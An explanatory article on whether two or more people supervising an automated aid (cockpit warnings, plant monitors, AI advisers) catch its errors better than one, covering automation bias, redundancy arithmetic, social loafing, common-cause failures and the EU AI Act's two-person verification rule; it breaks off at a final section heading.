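# Do Teams Catch More Errors by Automated Aids Than Individuals Do?

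## What is being compared: one person or several, with the same aid

An automated aid is a computer system that monitors equipment, gives warnings, diagnoses faults or recommends a decision, while people make the final decision. Examples include cockpit warning systems, programs that monitor chemical plants, and AI models that advise doctors or courts. These aids are usually right, but because they are sometimes wrong, organisations ask people to catch their mistakes, and often ask two people instead of one where a mistake would be serious. Safety researchers call this human redundancy, meaning that two or more people have the same checking task so that one can catch what another misses. They disagree about how much it helps, partly because they compare different things.

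Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes a simple case from a cockpit simulation. A person sits at a screen with four gauges, each with a red zone at either end. A program monitors the same gauges, and when a needle enters the red, it posts a message with an instruction to press the button for that gauge. The person also has to handle a joystick and follow a map, so the messages are welcome. She knows that the gauges are always right but the program is only usually right. Suppose a message says that a gauge is in the red, while the gauge itself, on the same screen, shows a normal reading. She can see that the message is wrong by looking at the gauge. If she presses the button anyway, she has made an error by following the program.

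In a two-person crew, a co-pilot sits beside the pilot. Both are responsible for watching the gauges, though only the pilot presses the buttons, and both see the same false message. The error goes through only if the pilot misses it and the co-pilot either misses it too or keeps quiet. Each may be counting on the other to notice, although, as Skitka remarks, a second monitor would seem at first glance to double the chance that somebody does.

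### The errors in question

The pilot who presses the button without looking at the gauge shows automation bias, because she uses the aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information herself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term more loosely, for any tendency to rely too much on an automated system.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes a commission error by following an aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. A person makes an omission error by failing to act on a problem because the aid didn't report it. For example, a gauge goes into the red, the program posts no message, and the person does nothing because she was waiting for one. Skitka scored omission errors leniently. Any response, even pressing the wrong button, counted as a sign that the person had noticed something, so only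 complete inaction counted as an error.

The difference matters for a pair of checkers because a false message gives both of them something to check at a definite moment, whereas they can catch a missing message only if one of them is looking at the gauges unprompted.

Both errors also occur outside cockpits. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters (the people who run local branches). The system was not AI, but its users accepted its figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong. Many people must have been involved in the prosecutions, so the number of people around a system can't be much of a guarantee against these errors.

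Research on AI advice mostly uses a different pair of terms, overreliance and underreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how studies measure them, Raees and Papangelis (2026) define overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. An experiment then measures overreliance as the share of incorrect recommendations that people accept, and underreliance as the share of correct ones that they reject. Both terms describe behaviour rather than trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

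Overreliance is similar to commission error, but a commission error requires that contradicting information was available, like the gauge. Someone who accepts a wrong prediction about whether a defendant will commit another crime has overrelied on the aid, but had only their own judgement of the case to check the prediction against. A second person can settle the matter by reading a gauge, but if they have only an opinion to offer, the two may just disagree.

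Studies also differ in what they count. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answer quiz questions with AI help, uses a narrower measure.

*AI, Take the Wheel* defines overreliance narrowly, as switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. A broader definition counts every final answer that matches the AI's wrong advice. Suppose an AI gives a person wrong advice on ten questions. Before seeing the advice, she had the same wrong answer on four questions and the right answer on the other six. She then switches to the AI's answer on two of those six. Her overreliance is 60 percent on the broad definition (six of ten) and 33 percent on the narrow one (two of six). The narrow measure better isolates the effect of the advice, but researchers can use it only if they record an answer before the advice appears.

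### Ways of sharing the work

"Two people" can describe quite different arrangements. In parallel checking, two or more people check the same output at the same time, as a pilot and co-pilot do. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, use a stricter version. Their participants supervise a program that runs the reaction chambers of a simulated chemical plant. The program displays a diagnosis for each chamber, such as a high temperature, and the action it will take. An operator can verify the diagnosis by opening the raw readings, and a full check requires opening two readings. Operators in the shared condition believe that a partner at the next workstation has the same task. They are separated by a partition and may not talk, but a check by either one counts for both.

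In sequential checking, one person checks after another has finished, as when a pharmacist reviews a prescription that a doctor has already approved with a computer's help. Because the pharmacist checks second, she may know what the doctor concluded. If she doesn't, her check is called independent. But she may still be looking at the same computer output as the doctor, and that output can mislead them both.

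People can also discuss the aid's advice and settle on a joint answer. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), participants read a criminal defendant's profile and an AI model's prediction of whether that person will reoffend within two years. Some participants decide alone, while others talk in a chatroom until their group reaches a consensus. A group member who spots that the model is wrong must also persuade the rest. Timing may matter too, so Natali et al. (2026) separate "group-first" from "AI-first" deliberation.

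Real workplaces mix these arrangements. Two pilots watch the same instruments in parallel but also talk to each other, and a doctor may check a colleague's finished work and then phone to discuss it. So a finding about operators who were separated by a partition and didn't talk may not apply to a cockpit or a committee.

### What the team is up against

Even with the arrangement fixed, whether teams do better depends on what they are compared with. Suppose an aid gives 100 false instructions like the one about the gauge. Anyone who looks at the gauge sees that the instruction is false, and one person who sees this is enough to stop the error. A person working alone looks in 80 of the 100 cases. When she has a partner, each of them relaxes a little and looks in only 60.

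Each member now does worse than the solo worker, but the team misses an error only when both members fail to look. If their lapses are independent, that happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the team catches 84 of the 100 errors, slightly more than the solo worker's 80.

Another comparison is with two people who work alone in separate rooms and pool their results afterwards, so that an error counts as caught if either of them caught it. Each looks in 80 of the 100 cases, as a solo worker does. If their misses are independent, both miss an error with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the pooled pair catches 96 of the 100 errors.

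| Comparison | Errors caught out of 100 | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each team member against a solo worker | 60 against 80 | Do people check less when they share the job? |
| The team's combined result against a solo worker | 84 against 80 | Do fewer errors get through with a second person? |
| A real team against two pooled solo workers | 84 against 96 | Does working as a team gain or lose anything compared with working apart? |

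These figures all describe the same two people with the same aid. A researcher would call the team a failure if they reported only the top row, or a modest success if they reported only the middle row.

The top row is for studying motivation. It can reveal social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into a solitary one, but not whether the organisation is less safe. In the example, each member could slip from 80 cases to about 55 before the team lost its whole advantage over the solo worker. For this reason, Cymek and colleagues keep one score for each person's own checks and another for the team, which counts a trial if at least one member made a full check. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) likewise compares both the members and the combined team with people working alone. A team score is harder to interpret without individual scores. Cymek and colleagues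 criticise earlier flight-simulation experiments with crews on this point, because those experiments did not directly measure how much each member monitored.

The middle row is the most important one for a manager deciding whether to add a second person, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the two people's lapses are unrelated. If both get busy at the same moments, or find the same false messages convincing, they may skip the same 40 cases. The team then catches 60 errors and does worse than one person alone. If their lapses never coincide, the team catches all 100. Individual effort is the same in both situations, so the members' averages alone are not enough to work out the team's result.

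It also matters which individual the team is compared with, because a team can outperform the average person and still do worse than its own best member. *Labor division in collaborative visual search* (Wahn and Schmitz, 2022) reviews experiments in which people search for a target on a screen together. Some of these studies compare the pair with its faster member, some with its slower member, and others with the average individual.

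The pooled pair in the bottom row is a harder baseline to beat. *Enhancing Team Performance*, a review chapter on how groups work, gives the general formula. If one person finds the answer with probability p, then the probability that at least one of r people working independently finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^r. With p at 0.8 and r at 2, that is the 0.96 of the example. A second person always less than doubles the chance of a catch, but comes close to doubling it when p is small. According to the chapter, a fair baseline has to allow for the number of people and the time they spend. The pooled pair does this because it has as much labour as the team, while a solo worker has only half.

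Researchers on visual search call these pooled pairs "nominal" pairs. When measuring speed, they take the faster of the two individual times on each trial. Wahn and Schmitz use "group benefit" for a team's advantage over people who search alone and "collaborative benefit" for its advantage over a nominal pair. Two people who never communicate can still finish a search sooner than one, because the search ends when the quicker person finishes, so that gain should not be credited to teamwork.

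Pooling answers requires a rule for combining them, and the rule that one catch is enough suits gauges better than opinions. It also increases the number of correct instructions that are rejected. Suppose each person alone wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 correct instructions. If an objection from either person stops the action, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair rejects 19. Adding the second person reduces overreliance but nearly doubles underreliance. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a needless refusal is, so a study that reports only what happens when the aid is wrong leaves out results needed to judge it.

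The question is whether two or more people who share responsibility for an automated aid make fewer errors with it than one person would with the same aid. One view is that a second person helps, because two people seldom miss the same thing. A more sceptical view is that a second person adds little, because people who know they have a partner may check less, and because the same wrong message from the aid reaches them both. A third view is that the number of people matters very little by itself, and that the result depends on how they share the work, including what each of them knows about the other's answer and whether anyone will look at their individual performance.

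## The case that a second person adds protection

People who favour a second checker and their critics agree that one person watching a reliable machine will sometimes miss its mistakes. Cymek and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to monitoring and that their vigilance may fade the longer they watch. Adding a second operator is easy and in theory cuts the number of missed faults to a tenth, a reduction that would be very hard to achieve by improving one operator's performance.

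### The arithmetic

Suppose a checker misses a wrong message with probability m, and a second, equally good checker reviews the messages she missed. If his misses are independent of hers, he will miss a share m of those messages too, so the probability that both miss a given wrong message is m × m. For n equally good, independent checkers, the probability that all of them miss it is mⁿ.

If m is 0.1, then out of 1,000 wrong messages, 100 get past one checker, 10 get past two and one gets past three. The second checker stops 90 errors and the third stops nine, which may be why so many organisations are content with two.

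Engineers first worked out the case for redundancy in machines. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a dependable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the majority answer, which could make the system more reliable than any of its components.

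Regulators also had reason to like redundancy because it lets engineers calculate failure rates that are too low to establish in laboratory tests. Downer explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration wants the safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, which is more than 100,000 years. If tests show that one part fails with probability 0.0001 over some period, an engineer can multiply to find that two such parts, if they fail independently, will both fail with probability 0.00000001.

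Many safety analysts have applied the same reasoning to people as to parts. According to Cymek and colleagues, these analysts recommend having extra people monitor systems, particularly in settings such as nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft. The practice is common in other industries too. Cheng (2005) observes in *Redundancy and Reliability* that organisations often assign two or more staff to a key operation that one of them could complete alone.

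### Who can stop the aid

The formula mⁿ applies when one person catching an error is enough to stop the aid. But checkers also object to correct instructions, and whether a second person helps depends on how many objections it takes to stop the aid.

Suppose again that two checkers each detect 80 percent of wrong instructions and object to 10 percent of correct ones, independently of each other. If one objection is enough to stop an instruction, the pair stops 96 percent of wrong instructions and 19 percent of correct ones. If both have to object, the pair stops only 64 percent (0.8²) of wrong instructions, but just 1 percent (0.1²) of correct ones.

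| Objections needed to stop the aid | Wrong instructions stopped | Correct instructions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a person working alone | 80% | 10% |
| One, from either of two people | 96% | 19% |
| Two, from both of two people | 64% | 1% |
| Two, from any of three people | 90% | 3% |

If both people must object, a crew of two can catch fewer errors than one person alone, even if nobody slacks off. With two people, the organisation has to choose whether it would rather have more missed errors or more false alarms. Adding a third person and taking a majority vote, which is von Neumann's method, reduces both compared with a lone checker.

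Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, used the case of NASA to bring two kinds of error into the theory of reliable organisations. A space agency can launch when it should have waited, or wait when it could safely have launched. Adding people who can veto a launch protects against the first error but makes the second more likely.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose it gives 1,000 instructions, of which 10 are wrong. A lone checker stops eight of the 10, along with 99 of the 990 correct ones. If either of two checkers can stop an instruction, they catch 9.6 of the 10 on average and needlessly stop about 188 correct ones. The second person prevents 1.6 more errors but adds 89 false alarms, or about 56 for each error prevented.

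That may be perfectly acceptable in a cockpit, where an objection doesn't have to be the final word and can simply make both pilots look at the gauge again. Looking at a gauge 56 times is a small burden compared with one serious mistake. The tradeoff is worse where each objection sets off a long investigation, or where there is no gauge to settle the question.

### Landau's defence of duplication

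The best-known argument for building organisations this way comes from the political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with an emergency landing that Landau's plane made after developing a rudder fault. The pilot told him afterwards that he had compensated by using other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system", and that this is why it performs reliably and can adapt when something breaks.

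Landau criticised administrators who thought it wasteful for two offices to do the same work. Their ideal organisation had no overlap, and every unit fitted exactly with the next. Landau thought such an organisation would need perfectly reliable units.

A simple calculation supports his argument. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the blog Acquisition Talk that quotes the article at length, gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each of which works 99 percent of the time. If every step has to work, the whole process succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time. If each step has a backup that is just as fallible and fails independently, the process succeeds about 99 percent of the time without anyone getting better at the job, because the probability that a step fails drops to 0.01² = 0.0001.

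Landau took from von Neumann the result that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". Each added person divides the failures by the same factor. Landau accepted that the cost could become prohibitive for an organisation that wanted to be nearly fail-safe, but thought the rapid gain in reliability would often keep it manageable.

Duplication can also reveal errors that would otherwise stay hidden. Acquisition Talk, a blog, reports that the US Department of Defense was paying more than $400 million per rocket launch on average. It argues that nobody would have known how excessive this was if SpaceX, a rival supplier, had not shown that a launch could cost less than $100 million. Similarly, if two checkers disagree about a message, at least one of them is wrong, and both have a reason to look again that a person working alone would not have.

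Landau continued the attack in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, where he and Chisholm called efficiency "the most pernicious doctrine ever laid on the public administration".

Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, developed the argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a book about redundancy in government. One of his examples, which fs.blog quotes, is a car with two independent braking circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred, and adding a third circuit would cut the chance of total failure to one in a thousand.

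The brakes are parallel because each circuit can do the whole job. Some arrangements that look redundant on a staffing chart don't meet this condition. Two operators who each check half the gauges have less work and may do it better, but neither is a backup for the other. The formula mⁿ applies only when both people check the same thing.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Many workplace rules and practices are based on this view, such as requiring two pilots on an airliner and having two doctors read the same scan. The European Union has now included it in its AI Act for systems that identify people by their physical features.

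The rule covers remote biometric identification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines this as a system that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. One example is a camera that compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The Act puts one-to-one comparisons, such as checking a traveller's face against their passport photo, in a separate category called biometric verification.

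The fifth paragraph of the Act's article on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, forbids the deployer (the organisation using the system) to act or decide on the basis of an identification unless two or more people who are competent, trained and authorised to do so have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The fourth paragraph names automation bias as something human overseers should remain aware of, so the lawmakers knew about the problem and, for this one type of system, also required a second person.

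Although both people have to confirm the match, this is the "either of two" rule from the table rather than the "both" rule, because either person can block it. If the figures in the table applied, 20 of every 100 false matches would get past one person and four would get past two. But the pair would also reject 19 of every 100 true matches, compared with 10 for one person.

The lawmakers gave their reason in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. The recital, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, refers to the significant consequences an incorrect match can have for the person concerned. It also allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, and it warns against unnecessary burdens.

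The rule is therefore weaker than it first appears. "Separately" suggests two independent checks, but nothing in the paragraph prohibits the second person from knowing what the first one decided. An operator who has just run the search and believes the result could confirm it, then pass it to a colleague with a remark that it looks right. The text leaves open whether that counts as separate verification.

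Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the requirement, but only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Yet the recital's reason for the rule seems strongest in these areas, because a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

As of December 2026, the rule does not yet apply. The high-risk provisions were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. The new date for the category that includes remote biometric identification is 2 December 2027. The official explanation for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

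If a system was already on the market before that date, the rule applies only once its design changes significantly. This also covers new copies of the same unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if their design hasn't changed.

### What has to be true

The case for a second person holds only if the two checkers miss errors independently of each other and each works as hard as they would alone.

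Engineers have learned to be careful about assuming that a backup will work when the original fails. In June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its maiden flight and broke up. Downer explains that the guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle, so the computer shut down and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical and shut down for the same reason milliseconds later. Similarly, two people who find the same false message convincing are not much better protected than one.

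Defenders of the second person can fairly argue that two people are less alike than two copies of a computer, because they have different experience and look at different moments. A second checker also does not need to be fully independent to be useful. Suppose each person misses an error with probability m, and the second person misses an error that the first has already missed with probability c. Both then miss it with probability m × c. If m is 0.1 and the two are fully independent, c is also 0.1 and one error in 100 gets through. If c is 0.5, five in 100 get through, which is still half the ten that one person would let through.

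The second assumption doesn't have to hold exactly either. Suppose that having a partner makes each person less careful, raising their probability of missing an error from m to k. If their misses are independent, the pair still misses fewer errors than one person alone as long as k² is less than m. For m = 0.1, k can rise to almost 0.32, so each checker could become three times as likely to miss an error and the pair would still do slightly better.

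If both assumptions fail together, a second person may add no protection. Suppose each person's miss rate doubles to 0.2, and the second misses half of the errors the first missed. Then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of the errors get through, the same share that one careful person would have missed alone, though the organisation now pays two salaries. This is plausible because both assumptions can fail for the same reason. As Cymek and colleagues point out, human checkers, unlike brake circuits, know about each other.

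## The case that a second person adds little, or makes things worse

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that putting more guards at nuclear plants could make the plants less secure. Experts had urged the US Congress to add guards after the terrorist attacks of September 2001.

Nuclear guards resemble a pilot and co-pilot, although they don't supervise a computer. They share responsibility for catching something that almost never happens, and each knows the others are there. In a reply in the same journal, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) points out that Sagan's problem comes up in almost any system where somebody has to decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

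Sagan thinks extra people can do harm by introducing new causes of failure, leaving the work to each other, or making everyone feel safe enough to take more risks.

### Backups that cause failures

Sagan uses aircraft engines to illustrate the danger of redundancy, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep a plane flying when the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. He assumes that 40 percent of engine failures are of this destructive kind.

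Suppose each engine on a plane fails on a given flight with a small probability p, and any one working engine can keep the plane in the air. Suppose also that 40% of failures are destructive, meaning they bring down the plane even if the other engines work. A plane with one engine crashes with probability p. With two engines, the probability of a crash is about 2 × 0.4p = 0.8p, so the second engine helps only a little. With three, it is about 3 × 0.4p = 1.2p, which is worse than with one engine.

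In a milder example from Downer, an engine fails on one flight in ten, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion. The plane crashes on 10 percent of flights with one engine, 2.8 percent with two, 3.0 percent with three and 3.9 percent with four. Boeing used far more realistic probabilities and also concluded that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more.

An exploding engine is one source of common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane had descended below the cloud. According to Downer, the industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Maintenance errors can also cause such failures. On one Lockheed L-1011,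 the same staff had serviced all three engines and left the same oil seals out of each.

Each new guard in Sagan's example could be an insider working for the attackers, which is the equivalent of the exploding engine. When two people check an automated aid, the equivalent might be a colleague who confidently says "that's fine" and so stops the other person from looking. The pair would then make fewer real checks than one person working alone.

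### Leaving it to the others

Sagan's second worry is that people who know they have a backup may relax. He calls this social shirking, and it describes the same thing as social loafing and diffusion of responsibility (feeling less personally obliged to act because others could act too).

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. If each had even a 5 percent chance of noticing the fault, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 would miss it was less than 1 percent. So either hardly anybody looked properly, as Norman thinks, or the reviewers shared a blind spot, and the crash alone doesn't show which.

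### Taking more risk

Overcompensation means taking more risk because a backup exists. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after a seal and its backup failed in a booster joint. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold weather would affect the first seal. Four senior managers at the company supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them about the backup. The cold then made both seals less resilient.

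Other writers blame pressure to launch on schedule, or an engineering culture that had gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. Sagan's account has the advantage of explaining why a reminder about the second seal was so persuasive, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

Overcompensation could undo the benefit of a second checker even if both people work hard. Suppose an aid makes 100 errors a year and a lone operator misses 10 of them. A second operator brings the misses down to 3 in 100. Managers then feel safe enough to use the aid for harder jobs, where it makes 400 errors a year, and 12 get through. An experiment that gives individuals and pairs the same aid with the same errors can't detect this, because the extra errors come from the managers' decision to use the aid for harder jobs.

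### How much slacking is too much?

In Sagan's numerical example of shirking, as Bunn describes it, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by some fraction, such as 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds if the guards fail independently.

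| Guards | Each guard, Sagan's assumption | Whole force, Sagan's assumption | Whole force, multiply by 0.85 | Whole force, multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Cymek and colleagues summarise Sagan's example as a gain for crews of two or three and a loss for larger ones, but on Sagan's figures a crew of four is about as good as one person, and the real losses begin with the fifth. So even on his assumption, the second person is worth having. The crew's performance collapses at six because he subtracts a fixed amount for each added person, which must eventually bring everyone to zero. Bunn doubts that people behave this way, since many facilities around the world employ large guard forces and presumably have some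 reason to.

Bunn also describes a case where effectiveness at first rises with numbers. One guard at a large site might be 10 percent effective, and each added colleague might multiply every guard's effectiveness by 1.2, up to ten guards. A force of nine would then succeed almost every time, although each member would be just 43 percent effective. This is plausible, because some guards at American plants told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if they had more colleagues.

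The earlier condition, that a pair with independent misses beats one person as long as k² is less than m, holds whatever the pattern of shirking. With d = 1 − m for the share of errors that a solo worker detects, and r = 1 − k for the share that each member of a pair detects, it becomes

1 − (1 − r)² > d, which means r > 1 − √(1 − d).

If a person working alone detects 90 percent of errors (d = 0.90), each member of a pair must detect more than 68.4 percent for the pair to do better, assuming they miss errors independently. The threshold is 1 minus 0.316, the square root of the solo miss rate of 0.10. The second person therefore adds nothing if working together lowers each person's detection rate by about 24 percent, from 0.90 to 0.684.

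| Solo worker detects | Each member of a pair must detect more than | Fall that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29.3% | 41% |
| 75% | 50.0% | 33% |
| 90% | 68.4% | 24% |
| 99% | 90.0% | 9% |

The better people are on their own, the less their individual performance can drop before pairing them stops helping. If two people each catch 99 percent of errors alone, each must still catch more than 90 percent when paired for the pair to do better than one of them alone. A drop of about a quarter isn't far-fetched, since Cymek and colleagues' participants made about that many fewer full checks when they believed they had a partner.

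### Why sensible people might leave it to each other

People don't have to be lazy to shirk. Varian (2004) explains in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that reliability is often a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from one person's effort whether or not they contributed. In a formal model Cheng built on this idea, adding people gives the system more chances to succeed but also makes each person more likely to fail. Whether the system becomes more reliable depends on which effect is larger.

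In a simple version with made-up numbers, each operator gains 10 points whenever somebody checks a message, and the person who checks it loses 3 points. An operator working alone checks every message, because each check leaves her 7 points better off.

With a partner, her check only matters if he doesn't make one. If he checks 70 percent of the messages, her check makes a difference 30 percent of the time, so it is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3 points on average, the same number she gives up by checking. The same is true for him, so if both check 70 percent of the messages, neither gains by checking more or less often. Nobody then checks 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the messages, though one person working alone would have checked them all. With three operators in the same position, 16 percent go unchecked, and with ten, 26 percent do.

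The operators could also settle into a routine in which one always checks and the other never does. The pair would then be only as safe as one operator and would cost twice as much.

Political scientists have studied the same problem in government. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a politician who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose how hard to work and may want a different policy from the politician's. Ting finds that several agencies can be less effective than one, because each would rather leave the work to the others.

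However, Ting finds that duplication can help the politician when the agencies don't share her goals. It helps less if even one agency's preferences are close to hers, and she may not need it if she can take the job away from an agency. By analogy, a second checker is probably most useful when the first has a reason to approve everything, for example because objections slow down her other work. If the first checker already cares about getting it right, or could lose the job for not checking, a second adds less.

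Adding agencies can also lower reliability even when nobody shirks, if needless delay is the more worrying of the two errors Heimann distinguished. If any of three reviewers can stop a launch, and each independently objects to 10 percent of safe launches, together they stop 27 percent of them.

### When both people miss the same thing

All the break-even figures so far assume that the two people's misses are independent. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human reliability in nuclear power plants gives simple formulas for cases where they aren't. N is the second checker's basic error rate, her chance of missing an error if the first checker's result has no bearing on hers. The formulas use N to calculate her chance of missing an error that the first checker has already missed.

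The table uses N = 0.1 and a first checker who misses 100 of 1,000 wrong messages. The last column repeats the break-even calculation for a solo worker who detects 90 percent, assuming both members of the pair slack equally.

| Dependence | Second checker's error rate after the first has erred | With N = 0.1 | Errors that get past both | Fall in each person's detection that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
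| None | N | 0.10 | 10 | 24% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 14.5 | 22% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 22.9 | 19% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 55 | 8% |

Under the formulas, a second checker with low dependence in effect repeats the first one's error one time in 20 and otherwise works independently. With moderate dependence she repeats it one time in seven, and with high dependence half the time. These fractions are expert judgements rather than measurements, so the results are rough.

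They do show a limit to what a better second checker can achieve. Even if N were zero, she would miss half of the first checker's errors under high dependence because she would repeat them, so adding her could at most halve the number of errors that get through. She could reduce that number by at most a factor of seven under moderate dependence and 20 under low dependence.

High dependence also means that much less shirking can erase the pair's advantage. Independent checkers can each become 24 percent worse before the advantage disappears, but highly dependent ones can become only 8 percent worse.

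### The shared aid as a source of dependence

Even if two checkers sit in separate rooms and never talk, they will tend to miss the same errors if they both see the same aid, because some wrong messages are more convincing than others.

Suppose nine in ten of an aid's wrong messages are fairly obvious, and each person misses 2 percent of them. The tenth is very plausible, perhaps because it fits what usually happens at that point in the shift, and each person misses 82 percent of messages like it. Each person's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10, the same as before. Suppose also that, for any given message, the chance that one person misses it is the same whether or not the other does.

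The pair's miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068, so 68 of 1,000 wrong messages get past both people, compared with 10 if every message were equally convincing. This is worse than the handbook's high-dependence case, even though neither person influences the other. A third person would reduce the number only to 55.

In general, if q is the chance that a person misses a particular message, and m is the average of q over all the wrong messages, then two similar people both miss an error with probability

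m² + the variance of q.

The variance measures how much the messages differ in how convincing they are. The optimistic estimate of m² is correct only if they don't differ at all. Downer makes a similar point about engines. If engineers build two engines to withstand birds of up to four pounds, a 20-pound swan will threaten both, however different the designs are.

This calculation assumes that the same messages fool both people. Two people with different training may be fooled by different messages, and the pair would then do better than 68. For this reason, a pilot and an engineer probably make a better pair than two pilots, although both will have learned to trust the aid if it is usually right.

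A missing message can also mislead both people at once, because both may take the silence as a sign that all is well.

### A warning about conditions

None of this proves that organisations should stop using second checkers, such as a second pilot in the cockpit. Bunn says that Sagan "provides a warning" without recommending against larger guard forces. Downer is sceptical of redundancy calculations but still thinks redundancy is an effective engineering tool.

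The arguments also don't establish how strong the effects are. Bunn complains that nobody has public data on how effectiveness changes with the size of a guard force, and asks whether there is "an elbow in the curve, and are we there yet?" He suggests collecting data from mock attacks on nuclear sites, with both sides using something like laser tag. But guards know when an attack is a mock one, which probably makes them shirk less than usual. Laboratory studies of checking may have the same problem, since few people relax completely while a researcher is recording them.

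Bunn also gives more mundane reasons why a larger guard force could be worse. Managers who add guards in a hurry may lengthen existing guards' hours or hire people with less training and weaker background checks. Interviews at some American nuclear plants suggested that this was happening after 2001. A hospital or control room that creates a second checker by giving somebody an extra duty could have the same problem.

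In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan used a computer simulation to find out which of Sagan's mechanisms matters most. In the model, administrators keep hiring guards until the site seems secure enough. Each hire adds strength but also raises the chance that an infiltrator gets in, because the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed. Security improves at first, then falls before reaching the target, and the administrators respond by hiring even more guards. Shirking wastes effort and makes the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation alone doesn't cause this reversal, but it makes the site more vulnerable to it.

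The simulation works out what follows from Sagan's assumptions without testing them. For example, the reversal depends on nobody improving supervision as the guard force grows. Ghaffarzadegan also reports that Yellman thinks Sagan's argument exaggerates the pitfalls of redundancy, and that Apostolakis doubts extra guards count as redundancy at all, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone. Apostolakis's objection applies less to automated aids, because one person who reads the gauge can usually catch the error.

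A second person may sometimes add a lot of protection and sometimes none, depending mainly on whether the two checks are independent, whether anyone can see each person's effort, and whether people judge the case before or after they see the aid's advice.

Engineers try to make a backup independent by giving it a different source of information. Downer mentions US Navy navigators who compare a ship's position from satellite data with its position from landmarks. Airlines that fly twin-engined planes across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. For an automated aid, a second checker who works from the raw gauges adds more than one who rereads the aid's message. Full independence is unrealistic, though. In the experiments Downer cites, backups with different designs were safer than identical ones, but less safe than fully independent ones would have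 been.

In the game with the two operators, making effort visible increases checking. Suppose the system records who checked what, and an operator loses 2 points for every check she skips, even if her partner made it. Each operator now checks 90 percent of the messages instead of 70, and only 1 percent go unchecked. If the penalty for skipping is more than the 3 points an operator loses by checking, both check everything. However, the record shows only that someone opened a reading, not that she thought about it.

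The order in which checkers see the case and the aid's message matters because a plausible wrong message can mislead only people who have already seen it. Suppose both checkers in the earlier example examine the case and note their own answers before the message appears, and this reduces their miss rate for the most convincing messages from 82 percent to 30 percent. The number of errors that both miss would fall from 68 in 1,000 to about nine. But both people would be doing the work the aid was supposed to save them, so an organisation might reserve this arrangement for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

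## Did two-person crews make fewer errors than people working alone?

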